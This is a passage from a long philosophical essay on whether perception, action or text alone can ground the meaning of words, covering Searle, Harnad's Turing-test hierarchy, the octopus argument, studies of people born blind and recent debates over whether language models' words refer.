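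Searle gave a further reason in *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), part of an exchange with Harnad. He argued that the man has no way to get from the shapes of the symbols to their meanings, and that the room as a whole has nothing extra that would help. He considered a comparison with water, which is liquid although no single molecule is, just as neurons can make a brain conscious although no single neuron is conscious. He rejected the comparison for programs because molecules cause liquidity, but a program's symbols can't cause anything beyond what the machine running them already causes.

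Searle then added that "what goes for the room goes for the robot". But the robot has a camera and a hand, and cups regularly cause the internal state that makes the hand close. Whether it returns with a cup doesn't depend on how anyone interprets its symbols. The man in the room lacks these links to the world, though they may not be enough for understanding. Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the whole system, but that answer doesn't work here because the camera and hand can't be memorised.

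### Why Searle can't do the robot's sensing

Harnad accepts the Chinese Room argument against programs that only handle text, and he rejects the systems reply in that case. He finds it far-fetched that memorising meaningless symbols could create a second mind in Searle's head. But he thinks the robot is different, because sensing isn't symbol manipulation. A sensor turns the light that falls on it into another form of energy, or into symbols. As Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, pointed out, this leaves Searle with two options:

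- He could take only the sensor's output. Then he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it is no surprise that he doesn't see. Harnad says that the systems reply would be correct here.
- He could take the sensor's place and look at the cup himself. But then he would see it.

Either way, we don't have an example of a person who does everything the robot does and still sees nothing. This is a good objection to the third premise, but it removes only one reason to think the robot doesn't see, and gives us no reason to think it does.

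It is also unclear how much the sensor contributes. A digital camera only turns light into numbers, and Searle could in principle do all the remaining calculations by hand. It would be strange if the camera's small step made the difference between full understanding and none. Harnad answered that sensing may not be a simple add-on like the light sensor that opens a bank's doors. His design relies heavily on internal copies of sensory patterns, and he insisted that a digital approximation couldn't replace them. His argument is therefore a much weaker defense against Searle's objection for a robot whose processing is digital all the way from the camera to the motors.

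Searle objected that Harnad had chosen sensors because they escape the Chinese Room argument, not because of anything we know about how brains produce thought. He also argued that if "grounding" means the same as "content", we don't need the new word, and if it doesn't, grounding is irrelevant to the mind.

In a response printed with Searle's article, Harnad, the best-known advocate of grounding in perception and action, suggested a third possibility. People can interpret a grounded robot's symbols as being about cups, and the robot's own dealings with cups also fit that interpretation. But he asked whether this gives the symbols intrinsic meaning or only a stronger form of derived meaning. He said that neither evidence nor logic could decide, so he left open whether perception and action would ever produce strong grounding.

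### T2, T3 and Harnad's bet

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 judging a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell its written conversation from a human's. Harnad turned this idea into a series of tests, which he set out most fully in 2001.

To pass T2, a machine must be able to exchange written messages with anyone, on any subject, for a lifetime if necessary, without people being able to tell it from a human pen-pal. Harnad (2001) added in *Minds, Machines and Turing* that the candidate must be man-made, because the purpose is to test an explanation of how minds work, but that it need not be a computer. The Chinese Room argument applies only to candidates that pass T2 purely by running a program.

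To pass T3, which Harnad also called the Total Turing Test, a machine must be able to do everything that people can do with words, objects and other people, for a lifetime, without anyone being able to tell it from a person. That includes passing T2, as well as finding cups, using tools and reacting to faces. The machine doesn't have to look human. By this standard, a robot that only fetches cups is what Harnad calls a toy, a model of one fragment of what people can do. A stricter test, T4, also requires the machine's internal workings to match ours, down to the neurons.

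Harnad doubted that anything could pass T2 without having the abilities that T3 tests. For example, a pen-pal might enclose a blue object with a letter and ask what the recipient thinks of it, and a computer without sensors would be unable to answer. He also found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world forever on the basis of hearsay, but language models have since given some reason to think one could.

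He bet that a machine that passed T3 would have a mind, and so would understand. His first reason is that we have no better evidence about each other, since we don't scan our friends' brains before deciding that they understand us. His second is that there are many ways to build a machine that plays chess, but far fewer ways to build one that does everything people do, so a machine that passed T3 would be less likely to be a mindless imitation. His third is that evolution can only select for what organisms do. If mindless creatures could have done everything we do, they should have survived just as well.

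Harnad asked us to imagine learning that nine close friends of forty years are all man-made. Three pass only T3, three also pass T4, and three are made of exactly the same biological materials as we are. He then asked which of them we could safely deprive of their civil rights. It is hard to name any, but we may be reluctant just because a mistake would be terrible, even if we don't know whether all nine understand us.

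The evolutionary argument is the weakest of the three. At most, it suggests that a mind was part of how evolution produced these abilities with flesh and neurons. Engineers use other materials and methods, so they might produce the same abilities in a different way.

Harnad called his bet a "hunch" and never claimed that it had to be right. In a discussion, Harnad (2011) denied that passing T3 entails understanding by definition, just as he denied it for T2.

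### Bringsjord's opposite view

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord agrees with Harnad that the Chinese Room refutes the idea that thinking is just running a program, but he disagrees about almost everything that follows. In *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems* (1993), he holds that people process symbols in a way that no ordinary computer can. He thinks that T3 isn't enough for a mind, that minds don't need senses, and that perhaps nothing physical will ever have thoughts that are really about things.

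He argued against T3 that behaviour isn't our only evidence that other people have minds. He has good reasons to believe that his wife, Elizabeth, has a mind, and many of them concern her body, such as her human eyes and ears and a brain much like his. A robot that passes T3 might have none of these, so he is more justified in doubting that it has a mind than in doubting that Elizabeth does. Searle had made a similar point about dogs, which we credit with mental states partly because of how they behave and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

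Harnad replied that nobody has ever known enough about a neighbour's brain to infer much from it. This seems to dismiss the brain too quickly, because we can know that Elizabeth has a human brain without knowing how it works, and the one human brain each of us can be sure about, our own, comes with a mind. Bringsjord is probably right that we should be somewhat less confident that a robot that passes T3 has a mind than that a person does. But having less evidence that the robot has a mind isn't evidence that it lacks one, so this doesn't show that Harnad would lose his bet.

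Bringsjord argues that thinking doesn't require senses, because we can easily imagine losing our limbs and all our sense organs and still thinking. Harnad answered that imagining something doesn't make it physically possible. Also, the thoughts of someone who lost their senses at forty might still depend on forty years of seeing and touching things. The example therefore suggests that a thinker doesn't need working senses at every moment, but it doesn't show that someone could think without ever having had them.

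### Schweizer's proposal to drop the demand

Searle argues that minds have intrinsic content, that symbol manipulation can't supply it, and that minds therefore aren't just symbol manipulation. Most defenders of the computational view accept that minds have such content and try to show that symbols can supply it too, perhaps with help from cameras and robotic arms. Schweizer denies that minds have such content, so he can agree with Searle that computation doesn't supply it and still hold that the mind is a computational system. The symbol grounding problem then disappears, because there is no intrinsic content for grounding to supply.

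Schweizer compares this with what happened to the word "atom", which originally meant something indivisible. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they changed the concept instead of concluding that atoms don't exist. Schweizer thinks we should change our concept of the mind in the same way, because intrinsic content has no causal role. A computer responds to the shapes of its symbols, and it would respond the same way whatever they were about. He also argues that physical influence runs in the wrong direction. Light travels from the cup to the eye, but nothing travels back from the mind to make a thought be about that cup.

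The first argument is not decisive. A vending machine responds to a banknote's size and ink, so it would accept a perfect forgery, but whether the note is genuine still depends on where it came from. Similarly, a thought could be about something even if what it is about made no difference to what the brain does next. Schweizer could reply that a banknote is genuine only because people have agreed on what counts as genuine, which is roughly what he says about representation.

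Schweizer drops the condition that made strong grounding strong, so his proposal doesn't achieve it. The proposal will appeal most to people who want to explain behaviour, and least to those who, like Searle, start out convinced that they know what "hamburger" means.

### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) examined the claim that a being can think only if it has, at some time, had the capacity to sense. He made the claim as easy to defend as he could by counting almost anything as sensing, including receiving input from outside, having sensory experience or picture-like internal representations, or being aware of one's own body. A "pure thinker" is a being that thinks but has never had any of these.

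A precursor of the idea is the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence fully formed and suspended in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought that he would still affirm his own existence. He isn't quite a pure thinker, though, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

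Chalmers claims only that a pure thinker, a being that can think without any senses, is possible in principle. He knows of no human examples and thinks it very likely that a person born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. He starts with a system, perhaps an AI, that has no senses but judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of such a system, and he holds that what we can conceive in this way is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't.

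He then looks for such a reason in five theories, which tie thought to sensory experience, relations with the environment, tool use, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version, about some thoughts, and a strong version, about all thoughts. For instance, the concept of red may well involve sensory experience, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. Only the strong versions would rule out pure thinkers, and Chalmers finds that the arguments and evidence support only the weak ones.

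A pure thinker would have severe limits. Chalmers thinks it could do logic and mathematics, think "I think, therefore I am", and have general concepts such as *cause*, *object* and *law*. It could wonder whether something outside itself was causing its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *walking*, and it couldn't think "that cup", because it has never perceived one. It could probably think about water only under some description. If it could exchange messages with people, it could learn many of these concepts from them, including *water*, though still not the full concept of red.

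Someone who doubts that calculators understand numbers will not find this argument convincing. When we imagine a machine proving theorems, we may be imagining a mind that thinks about numbers or a device that rearranges numerals, and the two look the same from the outside. Chalmers's argument works only if we are imagining a mind. He acknowledges that his arguments are far from conclusive, and he doesn't claim that any existing machine thinks. But anyone who says that understanding always requires senses now has to explain what the senses contribute to the concept of the number two.

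### Sloman's tethers

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, argued that the search for grounding revives an old mistake, the belief that all our concepts come from experience. People don't learn the word "electron", for example, by looking at electrons. In *Symbol Grounding Is Not a Serious Problem. Theory Tethering Is* (2010), he proposed that such words get most of their meaning from the structure of the theory they belong to. Observations and measurements tether the theory to the world by narrowing down what it could be about, but they don't supply the meaning of each word separately.

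Suppose a system knows only that three quantities obey the law q = r × s. This fits distance, speed and time, but it also fits voltage, current and resistance, among others. Suppose it then learns a second law, t = q × r. Distance no longer fits q well, because distance multiplied by speed is rarely useful in physics. Voltage still works, because voltage multiplied by current is electrical power. Pressure also works for water flowing slowly through a pipe, because pressure equals flow times the pipe's resistance, and pressure times flow is also power. The system can't tell a circuit from a pipe using these two laws alone, but it could with one reading from a voltmeter.

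The example supports both Sloman and his critics. Structure, in the form of two short laws, eliminated most of the candidates. But some ambiguity remained, and Schweizer argues that formal systems always leave some, even a theory as precise as arithmetic. Sloman could accept this, because he only needs tethers to reduce the ambiguity to a tolerable level.

This also helps explain the earlier puzzle of how a physicist can understand "quark" much better than someone who has memorised one definition, without ever having perceived a quark. The definition is a single sentence of the theory, while the physicist knows how the parts of the theory fit together and which measurements bear on it. If Sloman is right, a system needs some perception, or reports from others who perceive, for its theory to be about our world in particular, but it doesn't need a separate perceptual link for every word.

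### Mary and the colour red

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it was obvious that she would learn for the first time what it is like to see red. He used this to argue that the physical facts aren't all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

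Some philosophers reply that Mary gains new abilities, such as imagining red or recognising it at a glance, but no new fact. On either account, she lacked something that only seeing colours gave her. But what she lacked was quite specific, because before her release she could already explain why tomatoes are red, predict which paints would clash and correct other people's mistakes about colour. Chalmers suggests that if she reasoned perfectly, seeing red for the first time might not enable her to answer any question she couldn't answer before.

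Mary's case therefore supports the view that perception is needed for one kind of understanding of color words, which is knowing what the colors look like. It gives us no reason to think that perception is needed to understand "two" or "electron". Nor does Mary lack perception, since she has spent her whole life seeing shapes in black and white.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Mary is imaginary, but people born blind really have never seen a colour. Marina Bedny, Judy Kim and their colleagues have studied what these people know about how things look.

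*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

The pattern of disagreements between the two groups suggested that the blind participants had often inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. They might reason, for example, that a bat has fur because it is a mammal. A simpler explanation would be that blind people remember what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey, but then the groups should agree most on the features that are easiest to put into words. The researchers measured how easily sighted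 people could put each feature into words. Colour was the easiest, yet the two groups disagreed about it most.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind participants knew fewer facts about the colours of objects than sighted ones but understood how colour works. They were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and so were two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose. Both groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

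Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek", the researchers couldn't distinguish the two groups' judgements.

These results count against the view that a word for something visible has no meaning for people who can't see it. They also go beyond Harnad's zebra example, in which the learner could already recognise horses and stripes. No definition could teach people who have never seen colour to recognise red by sight, but they can still reason well about it, just as the driver can talk about her alternator without being able to pick it out.

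But blind people still touch bananas, hear traffic and feel their own bodies move, and they have spent their lives among people who can see. The studies show that someone can do without one sense, not that anyone could do without all of them. In 1991, Harnad accepted that taking away vision can leave a mind intact, but he thought it unlikely that a mind would remain if every sense were taken away. Chalmers makes the same point about Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, who still had touch, smell and taste and hadn't been born deaf or blind.

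### Which claims survive for each kind of understanding

The answers differ for the five things that might turn a working link into understanding.

| What understanding requires | Are perception and action enough? | Are they needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Content that can be mistaken | Possibly, with a history of learning or correction | For cups and water, some link is needed, perhaps through other people; for numbers, probably not |
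| Flexible use | No, though anything that passes T3 has it | Not for each word; whether a system could do without them entirely is open |
| Answerability to a community | No | Only some way to exchange messages |
| Something at stake | No | Yes for living things as we know them |
| Experience of meaning | Unknown, even for a machine that passes T3 | For the full experience of "red", yes; for "two", probably not |

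Much of the disagreement about whether perception and action are enough for understanding comes from confusing the claim that a camera and an arm are enough with the claim that passing T3, the robotic version of the Turing test, is enough. A camera and an arm clearly don't make a system good at reasoning. A machine that passed T3 would reason as well as people do, but only because the test requires it to do everything people can do. If it understood, we couldn't attribute that understanding to its camera and arm alone.

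Even if sensing makes a robot conscious, it may not give the robot an understanding of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sophisticated robot might be about as conscious as a dog, with desires and beliefs, without understanding any language. Such a robot could see a cup, and perhaps want it, without understanding the word "cup".

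## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

A text-only model has no camera or hand, so it has no perceptions of cups to link to the word "cup" and therefore lacks weak grounding. But its word might still refer to cups, just as the driver's word "alternator" referred to alternators although she couldn't find hers under the bonnet. Referential grounding is this relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it represents. Someone could believe that text gives a model's words referential grounding but that the model understands nothing.

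### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that text isn't enough. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders write about, but it's very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually can predict how each islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the answers itself.

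Bender and Koller used "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks on paper or movements of the mouth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The octopus has access only to form, the signals on the cable.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
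4. So the octopus can't learn what the signals mean.
5. A text-only model also has access only to form.
6. So a text-only model can't learn meaning either.

They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when an islander asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their retelling the islanders might never notice the switch. An islander may therefore have no way to discover by telegraph that the octopus lacks meaning, but this doesn't refute the argument, because none of its premises concerns the quality of the answers.

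The second premise covers both a message's relation to what it is about, such as a coconut, and its relation to what the sender wanted to say. The octopus might have one of these without the other.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. This premise would clearly be true if the messages and the islands were unrelated. But the islanders write about coconuts because there are coconuts around them, so the messages contain traces of the islands. Whether the premise holds depends on how much these traces can establish about what the words refer to.

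### One pattern, several worlds

Suppose we find a text in an unknown language that contains only three sentences: "dax zibs fep", "fep zibs wug" and "dax zibs wug". Here are three ways to read it, all of which make every sentence true:

| | dax | fep | wug | "x zibs y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen | the jar | the bowl | the cup | x is taller than y |
| The same kitchen | the cup | the bowl | the jar | x is shorter than y |
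| A family | the grandmother | the mother | the daughter | x is older than y |

A longer text would rule out some readings, as Sloman's second law ruled out distance. But it could never rule out all of them. Take any reading that makes the text true, and let π be a rule that swaps Anna's cup with the Eiffel Tower and leaves everything else alone. Now build a second reading. Each name stands for whatever π gives when applied to its old referent, and each predicate applies to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. If I(a) is what the name a stood for and I(P) is the set of things the predicate P applied to, then

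I(a) ∈ I(P) if and only if π(I(a)) ∈ π(I(P))

For example, "cup-22 is red" was true because "cup-22" named Anna's cup, which is red. On the new reading, "cup-22" names the Eiffel Tower and "red" applies to the tower instead of the cup, so the sentence is still true. The same goes for relations such as "taller than", and for longer sentences built with words like "and", "not" and "all". Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind famous.

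The argument shows that no amount of true text can determine what its words refer to just by being true. However, it applies equally to everything people say. If Anna's word "cup" refers to cups and not to an odd collection that includes the Eiffel Tower, something besides the pattern of true sentences must make it so. An obvious candidate is history, because cups played a part in how people came to use "cup" and the Eiffel Tower didn't. The argument leaves open whether that history also helps determine what "cup" refers to when the word is used by a model that learned from those people's writing.

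### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller similarly argued that a system that reads Java code without ever seeing it run couldn't learn what the code does. But code often contains assertions, lines stating that something is true, for instance that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues studied how much a system could learn from these assertions.

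Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner very good evidence. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets the right answer. It must then represent each expression so that a fixed procedure can tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context. They call this emulation.

They proved that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and labels each one with the first expression that has the same value. If the order begins with 1, 2 and 3, then "1 + 1" and "4 − 2" both get the label "2", while "7 − 4" gets "3".

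In many languages, though, an expression's value depends on its context, as the value of the variable x depends on earlier lines of a program. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of such languages for which no learning algorithm can perform the task. Roughly, the algorithm has to finish each representation after finitely many questions, but the answers could be the same for another language in the class that differs in a context the algorithm didn't ask about.

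English is full of such expressions, including "she", "here" and "the cup". But we can't infer from the second proof how badly a language model must do in English. The proof concerns exact success on every language in a specially constructed class, and a model could fail by that standard while being right nearly all the time. On the other hand, ordinary text is much worse evidence than the perfectly reliable answers the learner receives in the proof, since people lie, joke and leave obvious things unsaid.

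Neither proof is about what expressions refer to. A learner that succeeds with arithmetic can group "1 + 1" with "2", but the groups would be the same if every expression for the number two referred to the Eiffel Tower instead, and vice versa.

### Conceptual role, community and norms

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill responded to sceptics by arguing that much of meaning doesn't consist in reference. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is how an internal state relates to other such states. The state for "cup" might make the states for "drink" and "handle" more active, and lead to the conclusion that a dropped cup may break. They argued that language models probably capture important parts of meaning through these roles. They added that nobody can tell from a model's training data or design which roles its states have, so researchers have to look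 inside it.

This reply rejects the octopus argument's second premise. It works well for "the morning star" and "the evening star", which have the same referent but different roles, and for "unicorn", which has a role but no referent. But conceptual role can't answer the permutation argument, because swapping Anna's cup and the Eiffel Tower as referents leaves all the roles unchanged.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the history of a language model's training text may be enough for the model's words to refer to things in the world. Like Putnam, they held that a word's reference needn't depend on what the speaker knows, and they stressed the word's history in a community. For example, many people think of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name, though the philosopher Saul Kripke noted that Richard Dedekind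 had discovered them earlier. Yet when these people say "Peano", they are talking about Peano, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model's training text has this kind of history too, unlike a trail of ants that happens to spell "Peano".

If they are right, the octopus doesn't need to learn the relation between "coconut" and coconuts, because the word it borrows already has that relation. The first three premises could then all be true even if the octopus's messages are about coconuts.

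On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it as others do. A person who names their cat "Napoleon" doesn't intend this, and so starts a new chain. Training pushes a model to use "Napoleon" as the writers of its text did, but it isn't clear that this amounts to an intention, or that an intention is necessary.

The history of a word also doesn't show that the model itself means anything by it. A photocopy of a sentence about Peano is about Peano too, but that doesn't show that the photocopier has states that represent him. Unlike photocopiers, language models produce sentences that no human wrote, so we can't explain what each sentence means by what its author meant. But someone could still argue that the new sentences have only the meaning that English gives them.

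In 2024, Reto Gubelmann argued that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. He traced the problem to the theory that the mind computes with inner symbols, which must get their meaning from somewhere. On his view, words in a public language don't need to be grounded, because their meaning lies in how people use them and in the norms that govern this use. The problem would apply to models only if we assumed that they have an inner language of thought, or adopted a theory of meaning that he considers questionable.

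According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent*, Gubelmann thinks that fine-tuning brings models into some of these norm-governed practices. They object that people use models within such practices, but the models don't take part in them, because participants must be able to give reasons and take responsibility. A simpler case supports their distinction. A pocket calculator is subject to norms, in that we throw it away if it shows 5 for 2 + 2, but it isn't doing arithmetic with us as another person would. Unlike a calculator, however, a model can defend or withdraw a claim when challenged, which brings back the earlier question of whether being answerable to a community requires more than that.

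### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière aim to show that a model's internal states can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They first circulated *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2023, and the final version appeared in February 2026. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "cup" to |
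|---|---|
| Referential | Cups |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images of cups, or its representations of grasping them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "mug" and "drink" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "cup" |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database entry about cups |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding can connect words to the world, because the other four kinds of grounding it discusses connect representations to more representations. An internal image of a cup needs a connection to cups just as much as the word "cup" does. If the image is connected to cups because it resembles them, the resemblance provides that connection, and the link between word and image doesn't. The paper allows a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in reasoning.

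This treats Harnad's proposal a little unfairly. In his design, actual cups cause the robot's internal representations, and the robot corrects those representations after mistakes. A robot like this could satisfy both of the conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set. They and Harnad disagree about whether a system's words can also be grounded without using its own senses.

Their first condition is that an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Carrying information can't be enough for representation, since every effect carries information about its causes, and smoke can't misrepresent fire.

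Their second condition therefore comes from the teleological theories that philosophers apply to the frog and the air-gun pellet. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. For example, some neurons in the brain's visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there. Anyone who rejects teleological theories will probably reject this condition too.

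The first condition is fairly easy for a text-only model to meet. Cups affect people, people write about cups, and the writing shapes the model's weights. This chain is long, but humans rely on long chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have told them. The paper acknowledges that a model's *complete* dependence on other people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from living things. But it distinguishes needing humans to acquire a meaning from needing them to interpret it. A child needs her parents to teach her the word "uranium", but her later thoughts about uranium don't depend on their interpretation.

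### The arguments from fine-tuning and prediction

The second condition is harder to meet because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and its predictions are checked only against more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can also give the model's states a function that depends on the world. Their stronger argument is about fine-tuning, the additional training that makes a model more helpful and accurate.

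Suppose we ask a model at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. It gives two answers, A, "about 70 degrees", and B, "100 degrees". A judge who is looking only for accuracy prefers A. One method of using this choice, direct preference optimisation, changes the model's weights to reduce the quantity

−log σ(β[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as A becomes more probable relative to B. After many such comparisons, internal states that carry information about boiling points should survive or grow stronger, because they help produce the answers that judges prefer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, these states then have the function of carrying that information.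 If the model later gets water's boiling point wrong, it has failed by a standard that depends on how water actually behaves.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model has states that are about something, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since a simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings and a very impressive system might have none.

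Their second, more tentative argument is that predicting text may sometimes be enough to connect words to the world, without fine-tuning. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board, so training may select for internal states that track it, and experiments have found such states. They make a similar suggestion about what models learn temporarily from a prompt. Both suggestions work best for things like games, because a complete list of moves determines where every piece is. Even a complete set of books about cups wouldn't tell us where Anna's cup is or what it weighs.

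Because reference depends on history on this account, two identical models can differ in whether they refer to anything. In the paper's example, a model's weights are set at random and, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers, but its states would be about nothing, because nothing had selected them. Even a little further training could start to give them functions. Schweizer could object that whether the states refer makes no difference to what the model writes, and a defender could again answer with the example of the forged banknote.

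If text can satisfy both conditions, then images and bodies aren't necessary for referential grounding. They aren't sufficient either. Training a model only to match pictures with captions may not push it to track anything beyond them. Letting a language model command a robot body adds nothing unless training also changes the model according to how the actions turn out. With that training, physical successes and failures can give the model's states new functions.

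Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, know what their words mean, or have any idea of truth. A neuron can represent an edge without understanding edges, and they think the same may be true of a model's internal states. They also warn that the contents of these states may not match human concepts, because models learn so differently from us. A state that becomes active when the model writes about cups might represent something that only partly overlaps with our concept of a cup.

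### Selection by human judges

The formula for fine-tuning contains the probabilities of two answers and a judge's preference, which determines which answer counts as A. It contains nothing about water, so if the judges all believed that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere, the same procedure would favour that false answer.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, bases an objection on this dependence. Teleological theories became credible as accounts of animals that had to find food and escape predators. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so the flies themselves help select the detector. But a language model gets its connection to the world indirectly, from the people who rate its answers.

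This is a serious problem for the argument from fine-tuning because it revives the disjunction problem. The training might select states for tracking boiling points or for tracking what judges believe about boiling points. As long as the judges look up the facts carefully, their beliefs will nearly always match the actual boiling points, and nothing in the training determines which of the two the states have the function of tracking.

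But the objection doesn't show that models' states have no functions that involve the world. A pupil can learn about boiling points from a teacher's corrections, even though those corrections also depend on someone else's beliefs. And developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, a program can test whether a model's code sorts a list, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Such checks help more with programming and arithmetic than with physical objects such as cups.

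Cojocariu also holds, more generally, that organisms achieve grounding before they have language. A cat tracking a mouse is already connected to it. A child has met cats, touched them and perhaps been scratched by one before she learns the word "cat". The word then becomes coordinated with that pattern of experience, and reference consists in this coordination. A language model has learned only how people use the word, so it has no experience to coordinate with that use. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from sufficient skill with words.

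That conclusion may well be right, but it does little to weaken Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which rests on how a model was trained. Napoleon is a problem for the more general view. Nobody alive has met him, so if we can refer to him, we must do so through words and other people. Cojocariu could answer that each of us still needs *some* encounters of our own, and that no text can pass these on. This would explain why a model lacks the child's experience of cats. But our word refers to Napoleon without our having any experience of him, so it isn't obvious why the model's word couldn't refer to cats in the same way.

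### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Floridi and colleagues claim that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults written sources and interprets them. On the model's route, the person types a prompt, a model turns it into an output, and the person interprets the output. Their diagram also has an arrow from the human to the world for direct experience, but there is no such arrow on the model's route.

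If h is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that a well-informed person could have got every claim people would take from the answer from reliable sources. An airline chatbot's answer failed this test when it invented a refund policy. A correct answer about programming from a shop's customer service chatbot also fails if the shop's documents don't cover programming. A false answer can still pass if the human sources contain the same error.

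The formula therefore measures agreement with human sources and doesn't show whether a model's words refer. Floridi and colleagues' argument about reference depends on the missing arrow. In their view, a model learns that people *say* "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France. It finds patterns in what grounded people have written, and the user supplies the meaning. They accept that some internal states might track features of the world, but call this tracking parasitic on the grounding already in the text.

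This description leaves Coelho Mollo and Millière's position mostly intact, because they agree that the model's connection to the world comes through human writers. Floridi and colleagues also list ways a person might learn that Paris is the capital of France, including reading documents by people whose words are already grounded. They need to explain why reading connects the person, but not the model, to Paris. They can say that the person also has experience of the world and takes responsibility for claims, but these differences seem more relevant to whether the reader understands the sentence than to whether it is about Paris.

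They apply the same reasoning to images and to robots' sensor data, which they regard as more representations rather than experience. On this view, adding cameras to a model wouldn't give it what is missing, and it's hard to see what engineers could add that would.

In December 2025, Harnad replied that Floridi and colleagues were right that models lack grounding but wrong about what grounding consists of. He called their experience arrow a "pale abstraction". In his view, grounding requires being able to do things with what words refer to, as well as receiving input from it. He also preferred to say that models are *cheating*. He argued that indirect grounding has to build on direct grounding, which a model doesn't have. It passes T2, the written version of the Turing test, by finding patterns in an enormous amount of text written by grounded people, which Harnad compared to a superhuman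 set of crib notes. He thought Turing would have dismissed this as cheating if he had considered it.

The charge of cheating makes sense because Harnad wanted the test to help explain how minds work, and a machine that relies on nearly everything people have written explains much less. But if a student copies "Paris is the capital of France" from a crib sheet in an exam, the sentence is still true and still about Paris, even though it doesn't show what the student knows. Cheating undermines the evidence of ability or understanding without changing what the words refer to.

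### Referential profiles

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that words can bring their reference with them from human use, but thinks this leaves out how a model uses them. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that we shouldn't picture reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. We never observe such a hook in other people, and we judge that somebody is talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and keep to the subject.

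Rhee calls the organised set of these abilities and associations a referential profile. A person's profile for "Paris" may include memories of a holiday, while a model's can come only from text. In a sentence about the Louvre, the model has to use what it has learned about the French capital's museums, and in one about Paris, Texas, it has to avoid applying its associations with the French capital. Training turns the traces of how people use words into numerical relations that the model can apply in context. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding.

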